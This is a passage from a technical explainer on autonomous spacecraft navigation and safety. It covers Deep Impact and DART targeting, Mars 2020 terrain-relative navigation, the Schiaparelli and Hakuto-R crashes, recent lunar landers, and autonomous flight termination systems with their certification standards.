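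The team simulated the encounter with simplified code, then with the flight code, and finally on a test bench with the attitude control software. The probe had to hit a sunlit part of the comet. In simulations with one very rugged model of the surface, it succeeded in only 65 per cent of runs when it aimed at the centre of brightness, but in 97 per cent when the software analysed a picture and chose a sunlit site. The timeline in *Deep Impact Comet Encounter*, by Wissler, Rocca and Kubitschek, shows that the team also tested AutoNav in flight, with the Moon and Jupiter as targets.

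*Impactor Spacecraft Encounter Sequence Design for the Deep Impact Mission* (Kubitschek, 2005) gives the sizes of the three burns. Multiplying each burn's size by the time left before arrival shows roughly how far that burn moved the point of arrival.

| Time before impact | Burn | Shift in the point of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 1.27 m/s | 6.9 km |
| 35 minutes | 2.26 m/s | 4.7 km |
| 12.5 minutes | 2.29 m/s | 1.7 km |

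The probe was only about 2.2 kilometres off target when the first burn began. The second burn moved it 4.7 kilometres, so if the first burn pointed in roughly the right direction, it overshot by that distance. JPL's *A Cyber-Astronaut's Final Moves* (2005) confirms that the probe would have missed the comet after the first burn alone.

An engine error is unlikely to explain the large second burn. Before the flight, Mastrodemos and colleagues expected an execution error of about 4 centimetres per second in a first burn of 1 metre per second. Over 100 minutes, that error would produce a miss of 240 metres, which a second burn of 11 centimetres per second could correct. The actual second burn was 20 times that size. A wrong on-board estimate fits the numbers better. It may have come from an error in the camera's attitude or a shift in the comet's centre of brightness as the comet rotated.

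A burn that goes exactly as commanded is weak evidence that the planning software works. The probe's first burn looked like a success at the time. Deputy project manager Kuyer Patel told Space.com, in *Bullseye*, that when it worked, "the confidence just went sky high". But the thrusters had correctly carried out a bad plan. New pictures and two more burns then put the probe on a sunlit part of the comet.

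### Was OpNav the first?

Spacecraft navigated autonomously before OpNav, which Prokop predicted in 2021 would be "the first autonomous safety-critical onboard navigation system". NASA's definition of autonomy requires only independence from Earth. Deep Space 1 steered itself without Earth in 1999, during picture sessions and course corrections that could each last for hours, although AutoNav began them only when controllers had scheduled them. Deep Impact's probe steered itself without Earth for two hours in 2005.

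Neither spacecraft carried people, so Prokop's claim depends largely on the term "safety-critical", and even that is debatable. Deep Space 1's attitude control system relied on AutoNav for the positions of the spacecraft and other bodies, and Riedel and colleagues write that a failure just after launch could have endangered the spacecraft. If damage to an uncrewed probe counts as a hazard, AutoNav was both autonomous and safety-critical 24 years before OpNav flew.

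Apollo is a stronger counterexample. Its crews could navigate home without help from Earth, and their lives would have depended on it if contact had failed. Their navigation was not automated, since an astronaut took every sighting and approved every update. OpNav has a good claim to be the first automated system for bringing a crew home from the Moon using only images, but the word "autonomous" does not distinguish automated navigation from navigation without help from Earth.

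### Widening authority in steps

A programme does not have to choose between ground control and full independence. It can give planning software more authority as evidence accumulates.

| Authority | What happens to a plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | Engineers compare it with the ground's plan | autoNGC, March 2026 |
| Propose for approval | Nothing happens until a person agrees | Apollo's updates to position and velocity |
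| Execute with a veto | The spacecraft flies it unless a person objects | Deep Space 1, summer 1999 |
| Execute alone | The spacecraft flies it | Deep Impact, last two hours |

A programme can safely collect evidence by having the software plan burns without executing them. It could count how often controllers would have accepted those burns, and move to the next level only after a set number of good plans under varied conditions. Deep Space 1's team similarly rehearsed the first few operations of each kind on testbeds, and let AutoNav act without a well-tested prediction only after several had succeeded. Even then, Riedel and colleagues called the system "fully autonomous only by the invitation of ground controllers".

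At the veto stage, the software needs a rule for interpreting silence from the ground if contact fails. If it treats silence as a veto, the crew may miss a burn they need to survive, but treating silence as approval gives the software full authority when nobody on Earth can catch a mistake. Programmes should settle this rule before launch and test the software with the authority that rule would give it.

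On Orion, the astronauts could veto the plan, but they would need a way to judge it. Deep Space 1's rule of half relied on ground tracking, which they would not have. An automatic check is another option, and Advanced Space has tried one on CAPSTONE with burns from a different on-board planner. Such a check can reject a burn that is too large or would send the spacecraft into the Moon, but it will approve a wrong burn if it starts from the same wrong position as the planner. Planning several smaller burns, with new pictures between them, gives the crew a chance to correct that error, as long as enough time and propellant remain.

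## Landings and impacts that leave no time for ground help

A lander with a wrong estimate of its position has minutes at most to correct it, and rarely enough propellant for a second try. Engineers tested Orion's camera on 26 passes of the Earth and Moon while ground tracking guided the capsule, but they cannot rehearse a landing this way because a lander's first approach to its site is normally its only one. At Mars, the signal delay also rules out help from Earth during the descent.

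### Matching the ground to a map

NASA's Mars 2020 mission landed the Perseverance rover in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021. The crater is 45 kilometres wide and full of cliffs, dunes and boulders. Ground navigation was accurate enough to aim the spacecraft at the atmosphere, but NASA explains that by 3 kilometres above the surface, the position error could reach 3.2 kilometres, which was too large for precise navigation.

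The mission reduced this error with terrain-relative navigation, which matches pictures of the ground to a stored map. The process takes about 25 seconds while the spacecraft hangs from its parachute (JPL, *A Neil Armstrong for Mars*, 2019). Johnson, who led the work on the Lander Vision System, gives further details in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (2021).

1. From about 4 kilometres up, a camera takes one picture a second.
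2. The software uses the spacecraft's altitude and attitude to project each picture onto the ground, with the same scale and orientation as the map.
3. It takes five squares, each about 1.5 kilometres wide, from each of three pictures and finds where they fit best on a coarse map.
4. It calculates a first position from the 15 matches.
5. It matches up to 150 smaller squares per picture, each about 125 metres wide, to a finer map. A Kalman filter combines the matches with inertial measurements, which should bring the position error below 40 metres within about ten seconds.
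6. A second program, Safe Target Selection, predicts where the spacecraft will land and compares that point with a map of hazards. It can move the target by up to 600 metres.

The coarse map has 12-metre pixels and the fine map has 6-metre pixels, according to JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation*. In the coarse step, the software slides a square 128 pixels wide around a search area 1,024 pixels wide. If the search starts in the middle, the square can move 448 pixels, or 5.4 kilometres, in each direction. The search area therefore covers an error of 3.2 kilometres.

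A common way to score each possible position is the normalised correlation,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness values in the picture and the map, and ā and b̄ are their averages. Suppose one row of the map reads 20, 30, 90, 40, 30, and a strip of the picture reads 15, 45, 20. The strip fits in three places, which score −0.23, 1.00 and −0.50. The middle one is a perfect match even though the picture is only half as bright as the map.

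The formula allows for dimmer light but not for shadows that have moved, because moved shadows change the pattern. Johnson therefore lists conditions under which the system should work. For example, the Sun must be between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon, the ground must slope by less than 15 degrees, and its height must vary by less than 150 metres. Some matches will still be wrong, and the software discards those that do not agree with the rest.

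### 659 landings in the desert

Swati Mohan, who led guidance, navigation and control operations for Mars 2020, called the preparation a "trifecta of testing", according to JPL's *Tricky terrain helping to assure a safe rover landing*. Simulations, including Monte Carlo runs of the whole landing, covered the range of operating conditions. Engineers also ran complete descents on test benches with flight hardware, and used field tests with real ground and sunlight to check the simulation models.

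In April and May 2019, a helicopter carried an engineering model of the system on 17 flights over the Mojave Desert and Death Valley. On each flight the crew simulated several descents, for a total equivalent to 659 Mars landings. If all 659 had succeeded and been independent, they would have demonstrated a reliability of 0.995 at 95 per cent confidence. But many shared the same terrain, weather and camera, so they provide weaker evidence than 659 independent landings would. The flights also could not test the map of Jezero, which engineers had made from orbital pictures.

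The designers limited the damage a failure of terrain-relative navigation could do. According to Johnson's slides, the spacecraft could still land without it. Al Chen, who led the landing team, estimated that the spacecraft had about an 85 per cent chance of landing successfully in a good location without the system and a 99 per cent chance with it.

As with OpNav, it is much safer for a landing system to give no position than a wrong one. If the system gave no answer in one landing out of 20, the overall chance of a safe landing would fall only to 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.85, or 98.3 per cent. If it instead gave a wrong answer that often, and every wrong answer caused a crash, the chance would fall to 94 per cent.

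Perseverance had to land within 60 metres of the selected target. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) divides this allowance among errors in choosing the target, tracking position down to the surface, and steering. If these errors are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total error. An error of 40 metres from the Lander Vision System would then leave √(60² − 40²), or about 45 metres, for everything else.

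Just before landing, the team's best estimate of the accuracy was 33 metres. Flight data later put it at 8.53 metres or better, and pictures showed that the rover landed about 5 metres from the target.

A landing that close is fairly good evidence that the system was better than its requirement, at least in the conditions at Jezero that day. It could still be luck, since two 20-metre errors in opposite directions would also nearly cancel. If a system stays within its limit in 99 per cent of landings, and its errors follow a bell curve in every direction, then with a limit of 60 metres it would land within 5 metres of the target only 3 per cent of the time. That rises to 10 per cent with a limit of 33 metres and 79 per cent with a limit of 8.53 metres.

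### Hitting an asteroid nobody had seen clearly

On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, to change its orbit. Navigators on Earth guided DART for most of the journey. Four hours before impact, Johns Hopkins APL, which built the spacecraft, handed control to on-board software called SMART Nav.

Engineers could not give SMART Nav a map, because nobody knew what Dimorphos looked like. Observations from Earth had put its diameter at 150 metres, give or take 30, and the first pictures to show the asteroids' shapes arrived less than two hours before impact. The software instead grouped bright pixels into patches, found the centre of each, identified Dimorphos among them and steered towards it.

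The team built an extensive simulation environment to develop software that could cope with this uncertainty, and tested the targeting in flight before the final approach. The software first detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact and was tracking it steadily five minutes later. With a lower brightness threshold, it would have detected Dimorphos 82 minutes before impact, but lowering the threshold also lets through more noise.

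DART did not fire its thrusters until the software had locked on to Dimorphos. The team had seen this in about 14 per cent of the Monte Carlo simulations. The spacecraft then manoeuvred for a total of about 29 minutes. It struck within 2 metres of the centre of the sunlit area and within 25 metres of the asteroid's geometric centre.

Ground staff compared live telemetry with the simulations throughout the approach. The flight software could accept manoeuvre commands from the ground, so controllers might have intervened early on. But DART was about 11 million kilometres away, and a signal took 37 seconds each way, so controllers could not have corrected a problem that first appeared in a picture taken in the last 74 seconds before impact.

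### Schiaparelli's second of bad data

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli test lander on Mars on 19 October 2016. The parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 kilometres, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander then rotated faster than expected, and its inertial measurement unit saturated, reaching the highest rate it could report. The saturation lasted about a second, longer than expected, according to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016).

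The guidance software used that reading and arrived at a badly wrong attitude, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The radar altimeter worked correctly, but the software combined its measurements with the wrong attitude and calculated that the lander was below ground.

This example uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. Software can convert a radar distance into an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the beam's angle from vertical. At a distance of 4 kilometres and an angle of 10 degrees, the altitude is 4 × cos 10°, or 3.9 kilometres. Suppose the rotation sensor reports 150 degrees per second for one second while the lander swings out and back to 10 degrees. The software adds 150 degrees to the angle and calculates an altitude of 4 × cos 160°, or −3.8 kilometres.

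Schiaparelli's software responded as if the lander were on the ground. It released the parachute early, fired the thrusters briefly and switched on equipment meant for the surface. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up, according to the ESA statement reproduced in *Schiaparelli Incident Investigation*, a mailing-list discussion. It hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

The tests had not included rotation this violent. Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* lists four root causes from the independent inquiry: a parachute model that predicted much gentler motion than the lander experienced, the software's handling of saturation, weak fault detection, and poor management of subcontractors and hardware acceptance.

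More Monte Carlo runs with the same parachute model would probably not have revealed the fault, but a test that saturated the sensor for a second might have. After the crash, ESA reproduced the behaviour in simulation by giving the control system the erroneous data.

A basic plausibility check could also have helped in flight, because a lander cannot fall several kilometres in an instant. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that investigators believed the lander could still have landed safely with other checks.

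### Hakuto-R crosses a crater rim

The first Hakuto-R lander, from the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in April 2023 after its software rejected correct data. According to ispace (2023), the lander had completed its planned braking, was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second. Its software estimated its altitude as zero when it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface.

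The error began as the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater. Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129* that the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the laser range finder correctly reported a sudden increase in altitude. The difference between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the software allowed, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude readings from then on.

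This was a measurement-rejection test like those in Orion's navigation filters, meant to protect the lander against a broken range finder.

The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. At 1 metre per second, the remaining 5 kilometres would have taken 83 minutes.

Universe Today reports that ispace traced the Hakuto-R crash to a decision at a February 2021 design review to change the landing site. Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused* adds that the landing simulations did not properly account for the terrain along the route to the landing site.

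Orbiters had already mapped the rim, including the cliff that ispace missed, so a single simulated approach over the real terrain could have shown the problem. DART's engineers had to prepare without such a map, because nobody could know the asteroid's shape in advance.

In flight, an estimated altitude of zero without a touchdown was a clear sign that something was wrong. A rule could have made the software accept the range finder's readings again at that point. But this might have been too late, because the lander would still have needed enough propellant to descend 5 kilometres.

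### What to test again when the site changes

A change of landing site can make old test results irrelevant even if the code stays the same, because the software will receive measurements it has never been tested on. The unit tests will still pass with complete coverage despite this gap. For a crewed lander, a new site might also require a new human-rating certificate.

Engineers need to check the whole approach, because Hakuto-R's trouble began before it reached its target. At a minimum, they should simulate the altimeter readings along the new route and compare the largest jump with the rejection limit. If the lander uses pictures, they also need to make new maps and check the lighting at the planned landing time.

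Written limits like those for Mars 2020 make it much easier to judge whether a system suits a different site, because an engineer can immediately compare the site's slopes, terrain and sunlight with the conditions the system was designed for. The drop at Atlas is 20 times the 150 metres of relief that the Mars system allowed. Near the Moon's south pole, the Sun never reaches the required 25 degrees above the horizon, so the success at Jezero is weak evidence that the same software would work there.

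### Lunar landings since 2025

Before 2025, every private lander that had reached the Moon's surface had crashed or tipped over, according to Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025* (2026). In March 2025, Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost became the first to land without doing either. The table compares it with three earlier or later failures and one partial success.

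| Lander | Outcome | Altitude measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hakuto-R Mission 1, April 2023 | Crashed | Software rejected correct readings |
| Odysseus, February 2024 | Landed but ended up on its side | A laser altimeter malfunctioned |
| Blue Ghost, March 2025 | Landed upright and worked through 346 hours of daylight | No fault reported |
| Athena, March 2025 | Ended up on its side in a crater | Noise distorted the laser altimeter's readings |
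| Resilience, June 2025 | Crashed | The laser range finder gave readings too late |

Intuitive Machines' Athena lander came down about 250 metres from its target near the lunar south pole. The company's chief executive, Steve Altemus, blamed noisy altimeter readings, long shadows from the low Sun, and crater-recognition software that needed better tuning (Spaceflight Now, *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown*, 2025). The last two causes show why tests should cover lighting conditions. Newer crater detectors that use neural networks may help, but Candan and Servadio have tested theirs only in simulation (*Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation*, 2026).

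ispace (2025) blamed the hard landing of Resilience, its second lander, on an anomaly in the laser range finder. *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* (Sookdeo, 2025) reports that the range finder gave no altitude until the lander was less than about 800 metres up. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that telemetry stopped at 193 metres, with the lander still moving at 42 metres per second. Stopping in that distance on a vertical descent would have taken almost four times the thrust needed to hover.

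This was a navigation failure, but the company found no fault in the software. It said its corrections after the first crash had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). The flight may have been a weak test of those corrections, though, because the software had no range-finder altitude to accept or reject for most of the descent.

The failures in the table all involved altitude, but their causes differed. Resilience had a problem with its range finder, while the first Hakuto-R had a software problem that a better range finder would not have solved. A second altitude sensor of a different type could have helped in both cases, if the software compared the two readings sensibly.

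The landings expected in 2026 have slipped for reasons that say nothing about navigation:

- Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1 lost its autumn launch after its rocket exploded on the pad, as Lapointe (2026), in *New Glenn Explosion Just Gave NASA a Headache*, reported. Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) gives 2027 as its new target.
- China postponed Chang'e 7 until 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon*.
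- Voyager Technologies' Griffin-1 is now due to launch in January, according to 方 (2026), in *美民間登月任務Griffin-1將啟動 載運數十年來首台美國月球車*.

NASA (2026) reported in October that Griffin-1 had passed a series of ground tests at JPL. Engineers shook the lander, exposed it to launch noise and alternately heated and cooled it in a vacuum chamber. These tests show that the hardware can survive the journey, but not that the lander can navigate over the terrain and long shadows near the south pole.

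### How much one landing counts

One successful landing by itself demonstrates, at 95 per cent confidence, only that a lander's reliability is at least 5 per cent, because a lander that works one time in 20 has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Perseverance's landing provided stronger evidence because engineers could compare many measurements with their predictions. A successful landing can also leave faults undiscovered. IFLScience's *Mars lander crashed because it thought it was underground* quotes the view that if Schiaparelli had landed safely, its other weak spots would probably have gone unnoticed.

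A single failure is an equally poor measure of reliability, but it can undermine a strong claim, as the Remote Agent's deadlock did after about 3,000 clean runs. If the telemetry is good, a failure can also reveal a condition that engineers forgot to test, which they can then add to the tests for every later lander. Engineers learn little from it about the parts that happened to work, as ispace found when its second lander failed for a different reason.

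A test campaign can produce far more successes than flights can, and it can include emergencies too dangerous to try with a real lander. But its results apply only to the conditions engineers included, and Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R both failed in conditions their tests had not covered.

NASA plans uncrewed demonstrations of the new commercial landers before astronauts land in them. A lander with a one-in-three chance of crashing would still probably pass a single demonstration. NASA would learn much more by checking how close each measurement came to its limit, especially if the demonstration used the same approach and lighting as the crewed landing.

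## Autonomous flight termination in place of a range safety officer

A rocket that veers off course after launch can threaten a town within seconds. Large rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, which shuts down the engines or blows open the propellant tanks before the rocket can reach people. For decades, a range safety officer at the launch site decided when to use it. The U.S. Space Force told companies launching from its two main launch ranges, in Florida and California, to switch to automated on-board systems by 1 October 2025.

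Autonomous flight termination systems rely on the rocket's own estimate of its position and velocity, and nobody has to approve the command to end the flight. Before allowing such a system, authorities need evidence about its navigation, decision rules and explosives.

### Seconds to decide

In the older arrangement, radar and radio data showed the range safety officer where the rocket was heading. To destroy it, the officer radioed an arm command and then a terminate command. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the officer had three to five seconds to stop a failing rocket. Sending the command took part of that time, leaving about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide.

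In August 1998, a Titan IV lost control about 40 seconds after launch when an exposed wire short-circuited its guidance computer. Operators destroyed it five seconds later (O'Callaghan, Aerospace America, October 2023).

The officer also depended on the radio link. In May 2017, controllers lost contact with Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket, and a safety officer ended the flight. The company later traced the loss of data to a programming error in ground equipment. An on-board unit does not need that link and can keep working after the rocket passes over the horizon.

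The US Air Force first relied on an autonomous flight termination system on 19 February 2017, when SpaceX launched a Falcon 9, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### From position to command

NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles*, a 2024 bulletin by Prokop, reports that the only autonomous flight termination system the Space Force had approved at the time used the Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS). CASS works in repeated cycles, according to Cherry and Russett's *Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) Operational Release (OR) Comparison*.

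1. Satellite navigation receivers and inertial sensors supply the rocket's position and velocity.
2. For each of these sources, CASS predicts where the rocket would land if its engines stopped now. This is the impact point.
3. It applies the flight's rules, for example by checking whether the impact point has crossed a line on the map.
4. The sources vote on whether the rocket has broken a rule.
5. If the vote stays in favour of termination for long enough, CASS issues an arm command and then a destruct command.

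Suppose, in an invented example, that a rocket is at a height h of 32 kilometres and climbing at a speed v of 600 metres per second. Ignoring the air and the curve of the Earth, and taking gravity g as 10 metres per second squared, it would hit the ground after

t = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g = (600 + √(600² + 2 × 10 × 32,000)) / 10 = 160 seconds.

The rocket is 1 kilometre north of its planned path and moving north at 100 metres per second. With 160 seconds until impact, its impact point is 1 + 0.1 × 160 = 17 kilometres north of the path. A town lies farther north, so the rule is to terminate the flight if the impact point moves more than 20 kilometres north of the path.

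Suppose the steering now fails and the engines accelerate the rocket north at 10 metres per second squared. Each second of thrust moves the impact point about 1.6 kilometres, so the impact point crosses the line after 1.9 seconds. By then the rocket itself has moved only about 18 metres north.

The impact point moves another 6 kilometres if an officer takes four seconds to react, but about 160 metres if software reacts in a tenth of a second. The line therefore has to be much farther from the town when a person makes the decision, which helps explain why NASA lists smaller safety corridors among the benefits of on-board systems.

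CASS can wait before firing when a reading falls beyond the line. A timer counts up while the vote is for termination and down while it is not. If engineers set the unit to arm at 0.3 seconds and fire at 0.6, a glitch lasting 0.2 seconds has no effect. In a real emergency, the impact point moves about another kilometre during that delay.

The vote protects against a bad sensor. If two satellite receivers put the impact point at 20.4 and 20.6 kilometres and the inertial unit puts it at 17.5, the vote is two to one for termination. If only two sources are working, the settings for that flight determine whether one vote is enough or both must agree. Accepting one vote protects the town better but makes it more likely that a bad sensor will destroy a sound rocket.

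CASS also needs a rule for losing all its tracking data, so engineers set a "green time", which is how long the rocket can safely fly without data. In the example, a rocket on its planned path with no sideways motion would need about 13 seconds of full sideways thrust to move its impact point across the line. If the impact point were already at 17 kilometres, it would take only 1.9 seconds.

The main American standard for these systems is the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025). It limits tracking gaps to three seconds. A gap of that length would be harmless for the rocket on its planned path but too long for the one at 17 kilometres. The latest CASS release can set the green time automatically from the rocket's last known position or impact point. It can also correct the impact point for air resistance and wind, but this takes more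 computing time.

### The unit, the code and the rules for one flight

Authorities check three parts of an autonomous system separately.

| Part | What it contains | When it needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Computers, sensors, batteries, wiring and explosives | Each new design, plus tests of the equipment for each flight |
| CASS | Common code that predicts impact points, applies rules and counts votes | Each new or modified version |
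| Mission data load | One flight's boundaries, timings, sensors and voting rules | Every mission |

The unit's developer also writes a "wrapper", the code that connects CASS to the hardware. Sharing CASS saves companies from developing and certifying the most complicated software themselves, but any error in it can affect all of them.

Cherry and Russett describe two errors in the first release, which was certified in July 2015. If the predicted impact point crossed the 180-degree meridian, its longitude could come out as, say, 181 degrees instead of −179, and a rule might handle the two values differently even though they are the same place. The meridian is close to the International Date Line, where the F-22s' computers crashed in 2007. The other error could give wrong results when a rule used the same table twice.

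Cherry and Russett recommend the third release, whose latest update was certified in June 2026. It corrects the known errors, but it has 28,632 lines of code, compared with 13,460 in the first. A company that corrects the first release instead has to recertify it.

A mistake in the mission data load can make the system fail even if the code is perfect. CASS checks the file's format and uses a checksum, a number calculated from the contents, to detect corruption. The original 16-bit checksum would miss random damage about once in 65,536 cases, and the newer 32-bit one about once in 4.3 billion. But if someone draws a boundary on the wrong side of a town, the file will still have a valid format and checksum. Finding that mistake takes a separate validation campaign, for which the Space Force publishes a timeline and a template of test cases.

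### The route to certification

That template is part of a June 2026 collection of documents for companies launching from Vandenberg, the Space Force's California range. The collection includes a certification roadmap of the policies and standards to follow. The Space Force warns that the collection is not a checklist and that each company remains responsible for meeting the requirements agreed for its own programme. Those requirements come from RCC 319, its companion tracking standard RCC 324, and the Space Force's safety manual. Europe has no clear standard for autonomous termination, according to *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics*.

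Under RCC 319, approval has five main stages:

1. The company and the range go through the standard line by line and agree how each requirement applies.
2. They review the design, and after the final design review the company has to control any changes.
3. The company tests the components.
4. Engineers test the assembled system before launch.
5. The range reviews the final report and decides on any waivers.

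An autonomous system can replace the radio command system only with approval for each mission, vehicle and range. A rocket that has launched successfully with the autonomous system from Florida therefore needs separate approval to use it from California.

RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating this would take 2,995 trials without a failure, which is hardly practical for a system that destroys a rocket. The Range Commanders Council instead considers the requirement met, without a measured success rate, if a company follows the standard's design rules, tests its components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight.

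The component tests are severe because the system may have to work while the rocket is breaking up. Electronic parts must generally work from −34 to 71 degrees Celsius. Components must also withstand at least twice the highest acceleration expected in flight, or the break-up acceleration if that is greater, for at least five minutes along each of three axes.

No single failure may disable the termination system, so a rocket normally carries two units with separate batteries and cables, mounted as far apart as possible. The units need at least two independent tracking sources. Two units that each had an independent 3 per cent chance of failing would just meet the reliability requirement, but they would miss it if a software fault also disabled both in one flight out of 500.

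RCC 319 requires that no credible software fault can disable both flight termination units. A company can meet this requirement by following a strict software standard, without writing a second, different program. The Range Commanders Council also suggests a separate circuit that terminates the flight if the units' processors stop working normally. The circuit would respond to a software crash, but probably not to a program that keeps running and calculates the wrong impact point.

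The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, bases its flight termination requirements on conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. Above 0.01, an operator that relies on flight termination needs a highly reliable system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a reduced-reliability system is enough, and at or below 0.001 the operator doesn't need one.

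The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft published for comment that May, describes one way to get a reduced-reliability system approved. The system needs a predicted reliability of 0.900 at 95 per cent confidence, equivalent to 29 trials without a failure. The draft covers only single-use systems and excludes the termination unit's software, the tracking system and certain crewed vehicles. A company using an autonomous unit would therefore need other standards for the navigation data and the code that decides whether to terminate the flight.

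### NASA's unit and its reviewers

NASA developed its own Autonomous Flight Termination Unit (NAFTU) for any company to use at any US range. In 2015, the Defense Department had asked for an alternative to its ageing ground equipment. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, the team expected to finish the hardware in a year, but it took four years, hundreds of tests and several test flights.

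In 2020, NASA sent the flight termination software for review to the FAA, Vandenberg, Cape Canaveral and its own independent verification and validation centre. SpaceNews (2020) reported that the review found errors. David Pierce, director of NASA's Wallops Flight Facility, said the project had been on schedule until the summer and that he now expected certification in the first half of 2021. He did not say how many errors there were or how severe they were. Rocket Lab had a rocket and a launch pad ready at Wallops and was waiting for the certification.

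By early 2022, NASA expected certification at the end of February. Engineers had rehearsed the formal tests in December and planned to run them in front of witnesses in January. NASA also gave companies an advance copy of the software so they could start connecting it to their rockets.

NAFTU first flew from the United States on 24 January 2023, on an Electron launched from Wallops, according to NASA's *The Mission, Titled “Virginia is for Launch Lovers,” Launches*. Rocket Lab had planned its first launch there for the second quarter of 2020. The pandemic caused some of the early delay, but by November 2020 only the certification remained.

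The errors are good evidence for outside review, because the reviewers found them before anyone's safety depended on the unit. They also show the risk of treating certification as a formality at the end of a schedule, when a failed review can delay the launch of a finished rocket.

### Starship's 40 seconds

In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship began to tumble just over two minutes into its first full test flight. According to SpaceX, the on-board system automatically issued a destruct command and all the detonators fired as expected. But O'Callaghan reports that the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds before it broke up over the Gulf of Mexico. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the explosives took "way too long to rupture the tanks". He thought thicker air at lower altitude had probably helped to destroy the rocket.

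The software appears to have made the right decision, but its speed was of little use because the explosives did not break up the rocket promptly. The system would have passed a test that measured only the time until the detonators fired. To protect people on the ground, engineers need to measure the time from the rule violation until the rocket can no longer reach anyone, including the time it takes to break up.

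Musk said the system needed a much longer detonating cord, the explosive line that cuts open the tanks. The FAA required 63 corrective actions before it would allow another launch, including work on the termination system. SpaceX began installing a new one on the next Starship in mid-September 2023. When O'Callaghan wrote his article, there was no official public account of exactly what had gone wrong with the explosives.

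### When a crew is aboard

In RCC 319, a "fail-safe" system is one that terminates the flight if it loses power or its command link. For example, if a power cut of one millisecond would disable a termination unit, the fail-safe has to trigger after half a millisecond, while the unit can still act. In a bulletin on crewed rockets, NASA (2023) calls a flight termination system "fail-destruct" and contrasts that with "fail-safe".

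The wording differs because different people are at risk. On an uncrewed rocket, a unit that stops working leaves the public unprotected, while one that fires by mistake usually destroys only the rocket and its payload. With a crew aboard, firing by mistake could kill them before their escape system carries them away. The safe response to a fault in the unit is therefore not to fire, at least while the rocket is still on course.

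| System | Safer response to an internal fault | Main danger of the opposite response |
|---|---|---|
| OpNav | Send no measurement | A wrong position corrupts the navigation filter |
| Termination unit on an uncrewed rocket | Terminate the flight | A stray rocket reaches people |
| Termination unit on a crewed rocket | Hold fire and warn | An explosion kills the crew |

Adding a second termination unit makes a failure to fire less likely but a mistaken firing more likely. Suppose each unit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to fire when it should, and the same chance of firing when it should not. With two independent units, the chance that both fail to fire is one in a million. But either unit can destroy the rocket on its own, so the chance of destroying it by mistake doubles to about two in a thousand.

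NASA therefore requires the firing circuit in each unit to tolerate two faults without going off, so an accidental explosion takes at least three separate failures. If three independent barriers each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, the chance of an accidental explosion would be one in a million per unit. The drawback is that every barrier must also open when the rocket has to be destroyed to protect the public.

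Someone also has to know when a barrier has failed. With two barriers, the first failure may do no harm, and a warning would let the crew abort before a second failure could kill them. The Space Force requires monitoring of the barriers that protect ground workers before launch, but not of those that prevent firing in flight. It also allows the arming switch to be in ground equipment, where it offers no protection after liftoff.

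The two approaches conflict most clearly over when to arm the system. RCC 319 normally requires arming the termination system before the rocket's ignition circuits, so that it is ready from the first moment of flight. NASA's checklist for crewed rockets recommends arming only when firing is imminent. NASA says a design can and should meet both sets of requirements, as the Space Shuttle did.

In software built for uncrewed rockets, even individual parts of the code can favor destroying the vehicle. In the 2024 bulletin, NASA warns that after many unrecoverable errors, one more fault could destroy the vehicle. A crewed rocket must generally tolerate at least one fault without being destroyed, so a company cannot simply reuse a certified uncrewed unit. NASA certifies each crewed flight against its human-rating standards as well as the range's rules.

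The crew also needs time to escape. RCC 319 provides for a delay between engine shutdown and destruction but puts it in the range's ground equipment, so with an autonomous system, engineers would have to build the delay into the rocket. Shutting down the engines first makes the delay much safer for the public. In the invented example, the impact point moves 1.6 kilometres every second while the engines push the rocket sideways, but stays still once they stop, apart from the effects of air and wind. The rocket could still hit the ground with its propellant aboard, so the delay must be limited.

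### What people still decide

People now make most of the officer's judgements before launch. They choose the boundaries, the green times, the length of the firing delay and what happens when sensors disagree, as well as making choices that an officer might once have made during the flight.

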